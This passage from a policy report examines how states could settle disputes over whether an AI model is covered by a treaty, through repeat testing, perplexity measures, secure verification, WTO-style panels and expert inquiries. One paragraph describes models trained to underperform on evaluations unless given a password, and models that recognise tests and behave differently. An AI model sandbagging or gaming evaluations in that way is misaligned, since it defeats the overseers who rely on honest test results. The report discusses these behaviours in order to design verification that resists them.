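| Average of two | Covered, at 50.5% | 8% | 8% |
| Higher of two | Covered | 29% | 2% |
| Majority, with a third tester if needed | Depends on the third | 7% | 7% |
| Average of two, buffer from 45% to 55% | Undecided | Under 1% | Under 1% |

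A third tester adds little if the ruling is decided by majority vote, because a vote doesn't account for how far each score is from the threshold. Averaging all three scores would reduce both error rates to about 4 per cent. The buffer zone nearly eliminates wrong rulings but leaves both of these models undecided half the time, so undecided cases need a further step, such as testing on another 600 tasks. In the meantime, B could report the model without having to stop using it.

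Anti-doping rules contain such a buffer. The limit for the asthma drug salbutamol is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, but a laboratory reports a violation only above 1,200, which gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt over measurement error. Negotiators who worried more about missing a dangerous model could instead put the buffer below the threshold and treat a model as covered from 45 per cent unless B showed otherwise.

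Averaging the scores is hard to defend when the testers differ in skill. If A's institute got 55 per cent because it wrote better prompts, the model can do that well, and the 46 per cent mostly reflects the other tester's limitations. B could also gain from averaging by commissioning an incompetent test. The higher score is right in principle, because capability means the best the model can do, but accepting it automatically also rewards luck, as the 29 per cent in the table shows. It would be better for a neutral institute to rerun the method that produced the higher score on new tasks, using enough of them to bring the margin down to 4 points. The score from that rerun would decide the dispute, with a small buffer.

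### Biased results

Adding more tasks reduces random error but not bias, such as the bias from questions that have leaked into the training data, where a model may reproduce memorized answers. GLM-5.2 was only about 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 18 points behind on the private PortBench. Leakage is one possible explanation, though the benchmarks also test different skills. Testers can guard against leaks by writing new questions for each dispute. To reassure B that they didn't choose the questions after seeing the model, they could lodge a digital fingerprint of the question set beforehand and publish the questions afterwards.

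Errors in an answer key usually lower a model's score. For example, a treaty might cover models that score at least 50 on a set of 100 tasks. If the key is wrong on 5 tasks, a model that correctly solves 52, including 3 of those 5, scores 49 and falls outside the treaty. Before a ruling, both states should be able to examine every task on which the testers disagree and challenge the key.

The scoring rule can determine whether a model meets a treaty's threshold. A model that solves a task on 40 per cent of tries has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. For a hacking threshold, the chance of at least one success may be more relevant, since an attacker can try again. For a skill where a single mistake ruins the result, consistency matters more. The treaty therefore has to specify which measure applies.

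B might also cheat by training the model to do badly on anything that resembles the agreed evaluation. Researchers have built such models, with a password that restores the hidden skill, and found that a little further training on good examples often restores it too. Testers should therefore have the right to train the model, though B will resist this more than letting them question it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones at recognising them.

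### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that avoids most of these problems. It gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text before any later training. His essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

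To compute perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is guessing among.

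This is attractive for a coverage dispute because nobody has to write clever prompts or mark answers, and two testers with the same weights and the same text should get almost the same number. A text of a million tokens also gives a million data points. If the tokens were independent and their losses had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average loss would be 0.002.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes the other two: a developer can change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the format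 of the test, and a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures make the first objection convincing:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A treaty that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, which are both more capable by this index. It is uncertain how fast this problem would grow. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open models (95 per cent range 35 to 75). If that held for other models, they could gain about a year's worth of ordinary progress every two years without crossing a fixed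 limit. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies had a cap to work around.

Different companies' losses also can't be compared at present, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Two states could agree on a secret text held by the secretariat and measure loss per character, since models divide text into tokens in different ways. The testers would then need the model from before its later training, which B may not have kept. Loss could still serve as a second tripwire. A low loss would show that B had built a powerful base model, although a high one could not show that the finished model was weak.

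### Testing a model without handing it over

The American and British institutes could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because the developers had published the weights. A state accused of hiding a model won't publish it, and may consider the weights among its most valuable secrets. The accused state would need a way to let others test the model without letting them copy it.

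The simplest option is to test the model on B's premises. The testers bring their tasks, B runs the model on its own computers, and only the scores leave the building. CAISI and the British institute already test closed American models without taking the weights, by sending questions over the internet to versions that the companies have prepared. Visiting testers would need rules about what else they may see in the building, an arrangement that arms controllers call managed access. B's staff may also record the questions, so the testers could use each set only once.

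Secure hardware could protect both sides' secrets. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's operator cannot read, and sign a statement of which software ran. B would load the weights, the testers would load the questions, and neither would see what the other had loaded. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds such tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, using GPT-2, a small and very old model, as a stand-in. NIST reports that OpenMined also has a research agreement with CAISI.

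Commercial users already rely on this hardware, but it was not designed to resist a government with physical control of the machine. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an operator could forge the statement. China may also distrust hardware made by an American company. For now, secure hardware is good enough for checks between a company and its own government, but rival states would also need inspectors who can guard the machine.

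Even with perfect secrecy, the testers have to know that B isn't substituting a weaker model. A cryptographic commitment helps. B runs the file of weights through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and gives the string to the secretariat. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and changing a single number in the file would produce a different string. If B later presents a file with the same hash, it is the same model. Any laptop can compute a hash, so this part works now.

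The hash doesn't prove that the committed file produced the test answers. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can do that without revealing the weights. In 2024, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and one run of the British network test can use 100 million tokens, so proving a whole evaluation is still impractical.

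Spot checks are more realistic. B would store every question and answer, and the testers would pick some of the questions at random, rerun them with the committed weights on a computer that both sides had examined, and compare the answers. If a weaker model had supplied 5 per cent of the answers, 100 checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The testers would have to allow for tiny numerical differences between chips and control the randomness in how the model picks its words. No state has used this method in a dispute, but it doesn't require any new science.

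The hardest thing to prove is that the committed model is the one A suspects. B could properly commit to a genuine but mediocre model and submit it to an honest test. If the public can use the suspected model through a website, testers can send the same questions to both models and compare the answers, although B may have added filters or altered the public version. If B has never released the suspected model, testers need evidence from the site where B trained it. If B lodged hashes of saved versions at regular intervals during training, testers could rerun short stretches and check that each version leads to the next. Researchers have proposed such schemes, but nobody has shown one working on a frontier training run that the developer wanted to disguise.

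Without that record, inspectors would have to go to the suspected site, find the stored weights and hash them before B could swap the files. The American and Soviet teams of 1988 had an easier task because each could watch the other lower the bomb into the hole. A repeat test can therefore settle a dispute over the score of a model that B acknowledges having, using existing methods. If B denies having the model, inspectors would have to find it before they could test it.

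## Expert panels on the World Trade Organization model

If states A and B agree on how B made a merged model but not on whether merging counts as training, another test cannot settle the dispute. Someone has to interpret the treaty's definition. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit tariffs and other trade barriers, has long experience interpreting such texts. Its members started 438 disputes between 1995 and May 2012, according to *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Marceau and Hawkins, 2012). Small panels interpret the agreements and consult scientists when needed.

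### From consultations to adoption

Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the complaining state first asks the other for consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel. The accused state can block the first request, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it.

A panel normally has three members, usually trade officials, diplomats or lawyers from countries outside the dispute. If the two sides can't agree on the members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose. The panel hears both sides, sends them a draft for comment and publishes a reasoned report.

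The members then adopt the report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member objects. Adoption is nearly automatic because blocking it would require even the winning state to object. Before 1995, adoption needed consensus in favour, so the losing state could block it. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft AI agreement resemble that older system.

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven that considers only points of law. The members adopt its reports in the same way as panel reports. The whole process should take nine months from the creation of the panel, or twelve with an appeal, but it often takes much longer.

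### The scientists' part

Article 13 of the Understanding lets a panel seek information from anyone and consult experts. Member states must answer its requests, and the panel may consider a refusal when it decides what the missing evidence probably shows. Under Article 11.2 of the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a panel facing scientific or technical issues should seek advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the two sides. By 2012, panels had appointed experts in every dispute under that agreement except one.

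Appendix 4 of the Understanding provides for an expert review group, which would write a joint report on a question set by the panel. Officials of the disputing governments cannot serve on it, and their citizens can do so only if both sides agree or the panel can't find the expertise elsewhere. Both sides comment on a draft, and the final report is advisory. As of August 2022, no panel had set up such a group, according to the WTO's Analytical Index, a guide to how panels have applied the rules.

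Panels have consulted scientists individually instead. The first panel on hormone-treated beef did so to hear a range of opinions, and Marceau and Hawkins add that consulting individuals is cheaper and quicker. A joint report could also hide a disagreement that matters. But when scientists disagree, three trade specialists may have to decide who is right. *The Case for Incorporating Scientists and Technicians into WTO Panels* argues that panels cannot handle technical disputes properly even with outside advice. Joost Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer whom Marceau and Hawkins cite, opposes putting scientists on panels because they might dominate the other members.

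A panel usually finds experts by asking the relevant international organization or the two sides for names. Either side can object, but the panel decides. Pauwelyn points out that the best scientists have usually published their views, so one side or the other objects to them. Finding acceptable experts on AI would probably be even harder, since many of the people who understand the largest training runs work for the few companies that carry them out.

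The panel drafts questions in consultation with both sides, each expert answers in writing, and the panel, the parties and the experts then meet for a hearing. The experts may explain how something works or how risky it is, but the panel must decide whether a state has broken the rules. A panel under an AI treaty could therefore ask engineers how model merging works, but not whether it is "training" under the treaty. A panel also can't use experts to make the complainant's case. In a dispute over Japanese fruit imports, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that rested on an alternative measure the experts had suggested but the United States, which had brought the case, had never argued.

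The two sides may disagree about whether a panel needs experts. When Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on avocados, Mexico called the dispute scientific and Costa Rica called it legal. The panel sought expert advice because its members lacked the technical knowledge. The WTO also has a standing group of subsidy experts whose conclusions a panel would have to accept unchanged, but by 2012 no panel had used it.

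### Hormone-treated beef

In 1996 the United States and Canada challenged a European Union ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The panel and then the Appellate Body found that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. One scientist had estimated that hormones in meat might cause breast cancer in about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body accepted that governments may act on a respected minority opinion, but it gave this estimate little weight because the scientist had not studied hormone residues in meat specifically.

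The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed extra tariffs on European goods in retaliation. After commissioning new studies and revising the ban, the EU brought its own case in November 2004, arguing that the tariffs should end. The panel asked six scientists about the new European assessment. Two of them had helped an international committee on food additives with earlier evaluations, which the EU's assessment criticised. The panel appointed them despite the EU's objections.

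In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that there were "justifiable doubts" about the two scientists' independence and that the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing. The Appellate Body could not decide from the remaining evidence whether the revised ban was lawful, so the main question was still unanswered after four years. In 2009 the United States and the EU made a deal that gave hormone-free beef more access to Europe.

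The experts had also slowed the case down. The panel's chairman blamed delays partly on the difficulty of scheduling a hearing with them, according to *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, from the American trade negotiator's office (USTR). In a coverage dispute, the panel should exclude anyone who helped produce either state's score. If B is challenging the design of the agreed evaluation, the panel should perhaps exclude its designers too. These exclusions could leave very few experts to consult.

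### European approval of biotech products

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had in effect stopped approving genetically modified products in 1998. They also challenged bans by individual European countries on products the EU had already approved. The panel consulted individual scientists and several international organizations. *Backgrounder on WTO Dispute* (Suppan, 2005) reports that the panel postponed its ruling partly because the consultation had produced "a vast amount of material".

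The panel report in *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* came out in September 2006 and was by far the longest that any WTO panel had written, according to Bodansky and Lester (2007). The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that the national bans lacked adequate risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the products were safe.

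The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products favourably, which made the national bans hard to defend. A state's own tests can be strong evidence against it, so an AI treaty should require B to hand over earlier evaluations as well as the one it prefers. But the ruling came late, more than two years after the EU had started approving products again in 2004.

### New products under an old promise

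The third dispute was over whether an old definition covered new technology. In the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the main trading countries promised to charge no tariffs on a list of computer and telecommunications products. A few years later, computer monitors could show video from other devices, set-top boxes could record television, and a single machine could print, scan, fax and copy. The EU classified some of these as consumer goods or photocopiers and charged duties of up to 14 per cent.

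The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained in 2008. *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) describes the EU's argument that the promises depended on the technology of the time, and that newer multifunction products should become duty-free only after the parties had reviewed the list. The complainants replied that this would soon make the agreement obsolete.

The panel appointed no scientists because the dispute was mainly about words. According to its report, the WTO's *European Communities and its Member States* (2010), it sent the World Customs Organization questions about the international system of tariff codes and received a reply in three weeks. It then examined the wording of each promise.

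For monitors, the EU had promised duty-free treatment of "flat panel display devices" for products under the agreement, however customs officials classified them. The panel held that these general words covered a range of technologies, so a monitor still qualified if it had a type of digital video connector developed after 1996. If a state wants to limit a promise to certain technical features, it has to write the limit into the text.

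The promise on set-top boxes mentioned a modem for internet access. The EU argued that this excluded boxes with newer connections such as Ethernet or wireless. The panel decided that "modem" described a function, which the newer connections also performed. It also found that a built-in recorder did not automatically exclude a box. But it accepted that extra functions could eventually turn a box into a different product, and that officials would have to judge this case by case.

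The EU had classified printers under a tariff code for computer equipment "of a kind solely or principally used" with a computer, but it treated multifunction machines as photocopiers if they could copy at least 12 pages a minute. The panel looked at a machine's design instead of how its owner used it. It also found that the photocopier code described an older optical process, with components such as lenses and mirrors, so digital machines did not belong under it.

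The panel read "modem" broadly because the term described what a product did, and read the photocopier code narrowly because it described how a product worked. Negotiators of an AI treaty must also choose between defining terms by result and by method. MIRI's draft defines a training run by its method, so a panel might well decide that the definition excludes merged models. A definition based on the result could cover any new set of parameters derived from models that together took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

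A preamble about preventing dangerous AI might not fill such a gap. The 1996 agreement expressed a desire for "maximum freedom of world trade" in these products, but the panel thought this language should not affect its reading of the EU's promises. Conconi and Howse call that finding extraordinary, and another panel might decide differently.

The complainants also challenged the EU's published customs rules themselves, rather than how it treated particular shipments. They won because the rules would impose duties on at least some products that the promises covered. Even explanatory notes that did not formally bind customs officers were open to challenge, because the EU expected officers to follow them. If B told its developers that they didn't need to report merged models, A could challenge that guidance in the same way, using only public documents. A could win without revealing a spy or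 proving that anyone in B had merged a model.

### How far judges should defer

The standard of review is how closely judges examine a state's own decision. A panel could repeat the scientific assessment, or it could accept the state's conclusion if the state had followed a proper procedure. In the first hormones case, the Appellate Body rejected both extremes and asked for an "objective assessment of the facts".

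In 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body clarified that a panel reviewing a food safety measure should check that the science comes from a qualified and respected source, that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results support the measure. The science may be a minority view. The Appellate Body found that the second hormones panel had erred by, in effect, surveying its experts and siding with the opinions it found most convincing.

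Suppose an AI treaty covers models that score at least 50 per cent on an agreed evaluation. B's institute reports 46 per cent and A's reports 55. The standard of review could decide the case:

| Standard | What the panel would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Did B's institute follow a proper procedure? | B wins unless its procedure was defective |
| The WTO's middle course | Were B's testers qualified, and does their method support their conclusion? | B wins if its test was sound, even if A's was better |
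| Fresh assessment | What can the model actually do? | Depends on a new test |

Under the middle course, B would lose if its testers had given the model only one attempt at each task when good practice was to allow five. But if they had made a competent effort, the panel would have to accept 46 per cent even if its own experts thought 55 was closer to the truth.

WTO panels have a reason to defer that panels under an AI treaty would lack. Food safety rules let each state choose how much risk to accept, and in the hormones case deference protected a state that wanted to be more cautious than its trading partners. An AI threshold would be the same for every state, and B would be asking the panel to defer to its claim that its model was less capable. For test scores, a fresh assessment by neutral testers is therefore better. The middle course suits questions on which competent engineers can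 reasonably disagree, such as how to estimate a training run's FLOP when some logs are missing.

### The paralysis of appeals

The WTO made the adoption of rulings nearly automatic, but it still requires consensus to appoint members of the Appellate Body. The United States, which accused the body of exceeding its powers and missing deadlines, began blocking appointments in 2017. In December 2019 the number of members fell to one, below the three needed to hear a case. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the blockade has continued for six years.

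A state that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear cases. Because WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, the appeal blocks the ruling indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In September 2020, for example, a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods, and the United States appealed the next month.

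As a substitute, some members have agreed since 2020 to send appeals against one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Britain and Japan take part, but the United States does not. A full repair looks distant. In October, Norway's ambassador described members as stuck and frustrated and said he was "not really" optimistic, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

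An AI treaty could avoid this failure by giving appeal judges the same fallback appointment process as panel members. In the information technology case, the director-general appointed the panel ten days after the complainants asked. The treaty could also let judges stay until their successors arrive, or let a panel's ruling take effect during an appeal. A voluntary arrangement would be a poor substitute, because an AI treaty needs both the United States and China, and either could stay out. A powerful state could still disobey a ruling under these rules, but it would have to do so openly instead of disabling the court.

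### Speed, secrecy and remedies

Public reasons would be useful in coverage disputes because the same questions will recur. WTO rulings do not formally bind later panels, but panels usually follow earlier reasoning, so states can predict how later panels will read similar words. Because rulings are adopted almost automatically, a state also does not need to win over neutral governments. A would need no neutral votes at the WTO for a finding against B, compared with 14 of 17 on the chemical weapons council described earlier.

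The time that cases take is a serious obstacle:

| Case | From first request to adoption | Outside advice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, 1996–1998 | 2 years | Individual scientists | Yes |
| Hormones, 2004–2008 | 4 years | Six scientists, two of them wrongly appointed | Yes |
| Biotech products, 2003–2006 | 3½ years | Individual scientists and international organizations | No |
| Information technology, 2008–2010 | 2 years 4 months | World Customs Organization | No |

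If B trained a model on 20,000 chips at the suspicious site for as long as the information technology case lasted, it would use nearly twelve times the computation allowed by a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A standing panel with its own engineers could work faster. Much of the delay in the information technology case came after the hearings, when the panel took eleven months to send the two sides its draft findings. The final report ran to more than 450 pages. A ruling on one definition could be much shorter, and states could ask for it before anyone had trained the disputed kind of model.

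Security exceptions are another difficulty. WTO rules let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and they excuse some trade restrictions on security grounds. In December 2022, panels rejected the American claim that the security exception covered tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its security, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. China complained that same month about American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States again said that national security was not a matter for the WTO. The same objection would arise in almost any dispute about a powerful AI model, so a similar exception could excuse B from answering at all.

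Panels can protect business secrets, but they are badly suited to evidence that one side cannot see. If A showed the panel an intercepted message in private, B could not challenge it, and the panel could not fully explain a ruling that relied on it. Holders of secrets may also ask for too much control. In an American copyright case, one organization offered the arbitrators data on condition that its lawyers could check any document before it was made public. The arbitrators thought this would breach the confidentiality of their deliberations and did not use the data. Secret evidence would usually be a problem in disputes over undeclared training runs, though not in those over published guidance.

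WTO remedies also don't compensate for past losses. A losing state has to change its rules, often within about 15 months, but doesn't have to refund the duties it has already collected. Conconi and Howse cite an estimate that the EU's duties on information technology products brought in about €300 million a year. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can impose trade sanctions roughly equal to its continuing losses, but such sanctions did not persuade the EU to lift its ban on hormone-treated beef.

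By the time an AI panel ruled, B might already have finished the model, used it and copied it to other sites. The panel would therefore need the power to order temporary measures while it considers the case, which WTO panels lack. If A had presented credible evidence, the panel could order B to pause the training run for a few weeks. A wrongly accused developer would lose that time, so the order should expire on a fixed date unless the panel renewed it.

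## Procedures that settle only whether a rule applies

A trade panel finds the facts, interprets the agreement and declares who broke it, all in one report, and this can take years. Some other agreements have people with no power to declare a breach decide only whether a rule applies to a particular project. In a coverage dispute, these people would decide whether B's model is covered, but not whether B should have known that or tried to hide it.

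### The Espoo inquiry commission

The 1991 Espoo Convention requires a state, before it approves certain projects, to assess how they would affect its neighbours and to let those neighbours and their public comment. The text, published in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), lists 22 kinds of project, including refineries, large dams and waterways for big ships. A listed project needs a cross-border assessment only if it is likely to cause "significant adverse transboundary impact". The convention sets no numerical threshold for this, and the state that wants to build is the first to judge whether its project qualifies.

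Under Article 3(7), a neighbour that expects to be harmed and has received no notification can ask for information and discussions. If the two states can't agree whether significant harm is likely, either can send that question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent. Each state appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a president who has no ties to either state and has not dealt with the matter before.

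Under Appendix IV, a state that refuses to cooperate can delay the commission's opinion but not prevent it. If the accused state appoints nobody, UNECE's executive secretary chooses the president and eventually the missing expert, which can take about six months. The commission then has two months to give its opinion, or four if it needs an extension, and it can finish even if one side stays away. A state that refused to cooperate at every step could therefore delay the opinion for about ten months.

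Romania was the first to use the procedure, against a Ukrainian project to reopen the Bystroe Canal in the Danube Delta for large ships. The canal would give Ukraine a route to the Black Sea that avoided Romanian waterways. Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but did not follow the convention's requirements because it thought significant harm across the border was unlikely. It approved the first phase in April 2004 and started work the next month.

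Romania first complained to the convention's Implementation Committee, eight states that review compliance, and then asked for an inquiry in August 2004. The committee set the complaint aside because the parties' rules bar complaints about a matter that is before an inquiry. The experts could therefore study the river without a parallel hearing on Ukraine's conduct.

On 10 July 2006 the three experts, including Ukraine's appointee, concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm in Romania. According to the Council of Europe, they found that dredging would, among other effects, change how the water divided between the Bystroe and a neighbouring branch. They thought the second phase could do more damage in some respects.

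An earlier dispute on the same river shows why a separate scientific finding is useful. Hungary and Slovakia took their quarrel over a system of dams to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1997 that it didn't need to decide whose science was better and told them to negotiate. They had still not agreed almost 25 years later, according to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, a study of both cases. Politics was a large part of the reason, but the court had also left their scientific disagreement unresolved.

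### What Ukraine did after the finding

Ukraine suspended work on the Bystroe Canal in June 2005. *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), by the Danube protection commission (ICPDR), reports that a dredger returned on 4 November 2006, four months after the experts' opinion. Ukraine said it was studying the issues the experts had raised. It did not notify Romania until April 2007, and the notice was incomplete. That December it gave final approval to the second phase, although it had already seen the Implementation Committee's draft findings on what it had to do first.

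The convention's wording may have encouraged this, because an inquiry commission's role is only "to advise" on the likelihood of harm. But the Implementation Committee, in findings that UNECE published with the record of the parties' 2008 meeting, treated an inquiry's conclusion as a fact that takes effect immediately and that neither side can challenge. Ukraine therefore had nothing left to study and should have notified Romania at once. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by stating that a ruling on coverage is binding and that the accused state's duties start on a fixed date.

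The committee found that Ukraine's approval and construction of the first phase, before the opinion, was not clearly a breach at the time, because Ukraine had assumed there would be no significant harm. But failing to notify Romania after July 2006 was a breach. An AI treaty could treat B as leniently if B's laboratory had honestly measured a model at just under the threshold. B would have to declare the model after a ruling against it, but would not have to admit to cheating.

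The committee also answered a legal question that the three experts had no authority to settle. The canal already existed, so Ukraine could argue that the works were not a new project. The committee decided that they were a "major change", which the convention also covers. A model that a developer has trained further would raise much the same question.

The parties declared Ukraine non-compliant in May 2008 and issued a caution, a formal warning that would take effect in October unless Ukraine stopped the works and withdrew its approval. Ukraine did not meet the conditions, and the caution was still in force in 2021, when the parties said that continued dredging was a further breach.

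In November 2022, Ukraine and Romania signed an agreement on how to carry out cross-border assessments, according to the Ukrainian legal charity Environment-People-Law. Ukraine's environment minister announced a settlement in December 2023 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20 year dispute over Danube Black Sea canal*, 2023). Romania's environment ministry said the works could continue if they met environmental rules (Romania Insider, *Ukraine, Romania settle dispute over Bystroye channel in Danube Delta*, 2023). The settlement did not quite end the matter, since Bejan describes the canal as an old source of tension that has returned to public attention (*Canalul ucrainean Bâstroe, un vechi subiect tensionat între România și Ucraina, revine*, 2026).

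The inquiry was also slow, taking about 18 months from its establishment in January 2005 instead of the four that the convention allows. In 2008 the parties decided that the time limit should start only once every member has been appointed. They also proposed letting an inquiry borrow up to $20,000 from the convention's trust fund, so that it could begin before the two sides had paid.

By the time the experts reported, Ukraine had largely finished the first phase of the project. The convention did not clearly require Ukraine to stop during the inquiry. The committee later argued that, given the convention's preventive purpose, Ukraine should have suspended the project as soon as Romania asked for an inquiry. An AI treaty would need to state in advance that a request for an inquiry suspends the disputed activity. At the suspicious site with 20,000 chips, ten months of obstruction would let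 B perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

### The neutral expert on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 reserves most of the water of three western rivers for Pakistan, but lets India build hydroelectric plants on them if the designs stay within certain limits. The limits are meant to stop India from holding back too much water or releasing it at harmful times.

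A commission with one member from each country first examines any question about a plant. If the commissioners can't agree, the question becomes a "difference", and either country can send it to a neutral expert if it falls under one of 23 technical headings in an annex. The expert is an engineer chosen by the two governments or, if they can't agree, by the World Bank. The expert's decision is binding on matters within his competence, and he must give it "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. Other disagreements are "disputes", which go to negotiation and then to a seven-member court of arbitration, as ASIL Insights (2025), a publication of the American Society of International Law, explains. The expert can declare that a difference should be treated as a dispute.

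Pakistan first used this procedure in January 2005, over India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab river. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, that May, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He had to settle four points, according to the trade journal Water Power Magazine. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007.

Lafitte accepted the dam's gated spillway, which Pakistan feared would give India control over the river's flow. But he cut the permitted operating storage from 37.5 million to 32.56 million cubic metres, lowered the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and raised the turbine intake by 3 metres. The Indian government announced in the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) that he had upheld the overall design. *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, remarked that each country could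 declare victory. An engineer can produce such an outcome more easily than a judge, because he can adjust a dimension instead of finding one side at fault.

However, Lafitte's work was partly legal. He held that the general rules for interpreting treaties allowed him to rely on current science and engineering practice when he assessed the design, so he was deciding how far a text from 1960 allows modern methods of keeping a reservoir clear of silt. Dawn described a report that welcomed the decision as a sound basis for settling future disputes but also found that it had reinterpreted the treaty.

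In 2013 a court of arbitration did not follow that reinterpretation when it considered another Indian plant, Kishenganga. It ruled that India may not flush out silt by lowering a reservoir below a certain level, except in an unforeseen emergency. Lafitte had regarded such flushing as good practice, but the court said his decision was binding only for Baglihar.

### Two bodies for the same questions

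After these two rulings, each country had a reason to prefer one body over the other. In 2015 Pakistan asked for a neutral expert to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. The next year it dropped that request and asked for a court of arbitration, while India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank paused both requests in December 2016 because it worried about contradictory rulings.

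The pause lasted more than five years. In October 2022 the Bank let both proceedings go ahead, and on the 13th it appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. Settling the terms of his engagement took until May 2023.

India boycotted the court, arguing that the treaty required the parties to go to a neutral expert first. The Business Recorder commentary had read the treaty the same way in 2007. The court disagreed and ruled in July 2023 that it could hear the case. In January 2025 Lino, the neutral expert, ruled that all seven points before him were technical differences that he could decide. More than eight years after India's request, two bodies had authority over much the same designs, and neither had decided whether either plant complied with the treaty.

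On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 23 April India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance", which the treaty does not provide for. The court ruled in June that it still had authority despite India's announcement, and in August it issued a general interpretation of the design limits. India rejected both rulings and did not attend when Lino's proceedings continued in Vienna that November.

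The treaty had survived earlier wars between the two countries, and the neutral expert had settled one serious dispute. But the technical procedure was still vulnerable to a conflict over something else. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could similarly disrupt a procedure for settling a coverage dispute between the United States and China.

### How the European Union classifies models

The European Union already has a procedure for deciding whether an AI model falls under stricter rules. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. However, the procedure involves a regulator and a company, not one state accusing another.

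Under Article 51, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that this is so if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Computation therefore shifts the burden of proof without settling the question:

1. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, this can happen before training ends.
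2. With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is classified as posing systemic risk.
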